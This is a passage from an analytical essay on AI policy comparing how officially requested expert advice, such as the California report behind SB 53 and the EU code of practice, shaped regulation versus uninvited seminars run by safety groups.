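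It is too early to say whether either set of rules has changed what developers do, which is the last step in the chain of influence. SB 53's sponsors argued that its requirements were minimal compared with what companies already did voluntarily. If so, the law mostly prevents companies from abandoning those practices. That could still matter a lot if a company wanted to drop its safety framework to keep up with competitors. But the maximum penalty for one violation is $1 million, at most 0.2 per cent of the annual revenue of any company that the stricter rules cover, so a company might decide to break the law and pay the fine.

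### An official request or an uninvited seminar

Policymakers in California and Brussels had already decided to produce rules and were waiting for the experts to finish, which is the clearest difference from a university seminar. A staffer who learns about incident reporting at a seminar still has to find a legislator who cares, a bill to put it in and a reason for others to support it. Wiener already had a bill, and the governor's request gave him a reason others should support it.

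A government that requests advice can also limit what it covers and who gives it. Newsom asked about advanced models, so the group left out jobs and the environment. He picked a prominent critic of SB 1047 as one of the group's leaders, which made it less likely that the group would recommend the same bill again. By contrast, a safety centre can choose any subject for its own seminar, including a ban that no governor would request advice about.

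Research can also influence an official group that didn't request it. The California report cites the paper by Casper and colleagues, which no government had commissioned, when it recommends "evidence-generating policy". The report also relies heavily on an index of companies' openness that Bommasani and other academics had built before Newsom asked for the report, and the bill's sponsors said that some of SB 53's requirements mirrored parts of that index. A safety group without an official role may achieve more by writing a careful paper that the appointed experts will read than by spending a morning with 20 staffers.

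Academic groups can also support a bill openly. CHAI and the University of California are both listed as supporters of SB 53, though the university had its own interest in the bill because it could host the new computing cluster. The list has about 50 other names, so neither can claim much of the credit.

Bommasani, Bengio, Anderljung and Anka Reuel of Stanford all worked on the California report as writers or reviewers, and all four were also chairs or vice-chairs for the EU code. If the two sets of rules resemble each other, this small group may be the reason. That suggests the four had considerable influence, but it also means the cases are not two fully separate tests of how well advice works when officials request it.

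Both cases also ended in rules, which makes them worth tracing but means we can't use them to estimate how often official advice works. Governments tend to commission advice when they already mean to act, so some of the advice's apparent success is due to the politics that led to the request. Other requests lead to no action, and the American government could ignore even the International AI Safety Report. Estimating a success rate would require listing every expert group on AI that governments have set up since 2023, including those whose reports went unread, and tracing each one's recommendations in the same way.

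Seminars would need the same treatment, but they would be harder to trace because most leave no text to compare with a bill. They may also influence whom officials ask for advice, in which case some of their effect would be credited to the official route. Stanford's institute had been teaching congressional staff about AI for years before Newsom asked its co-director for advice. He may have chosen her for her scientific reputation alone, but a university that regularly briefs officials is more likely to come to mind when a governor needs an expert.
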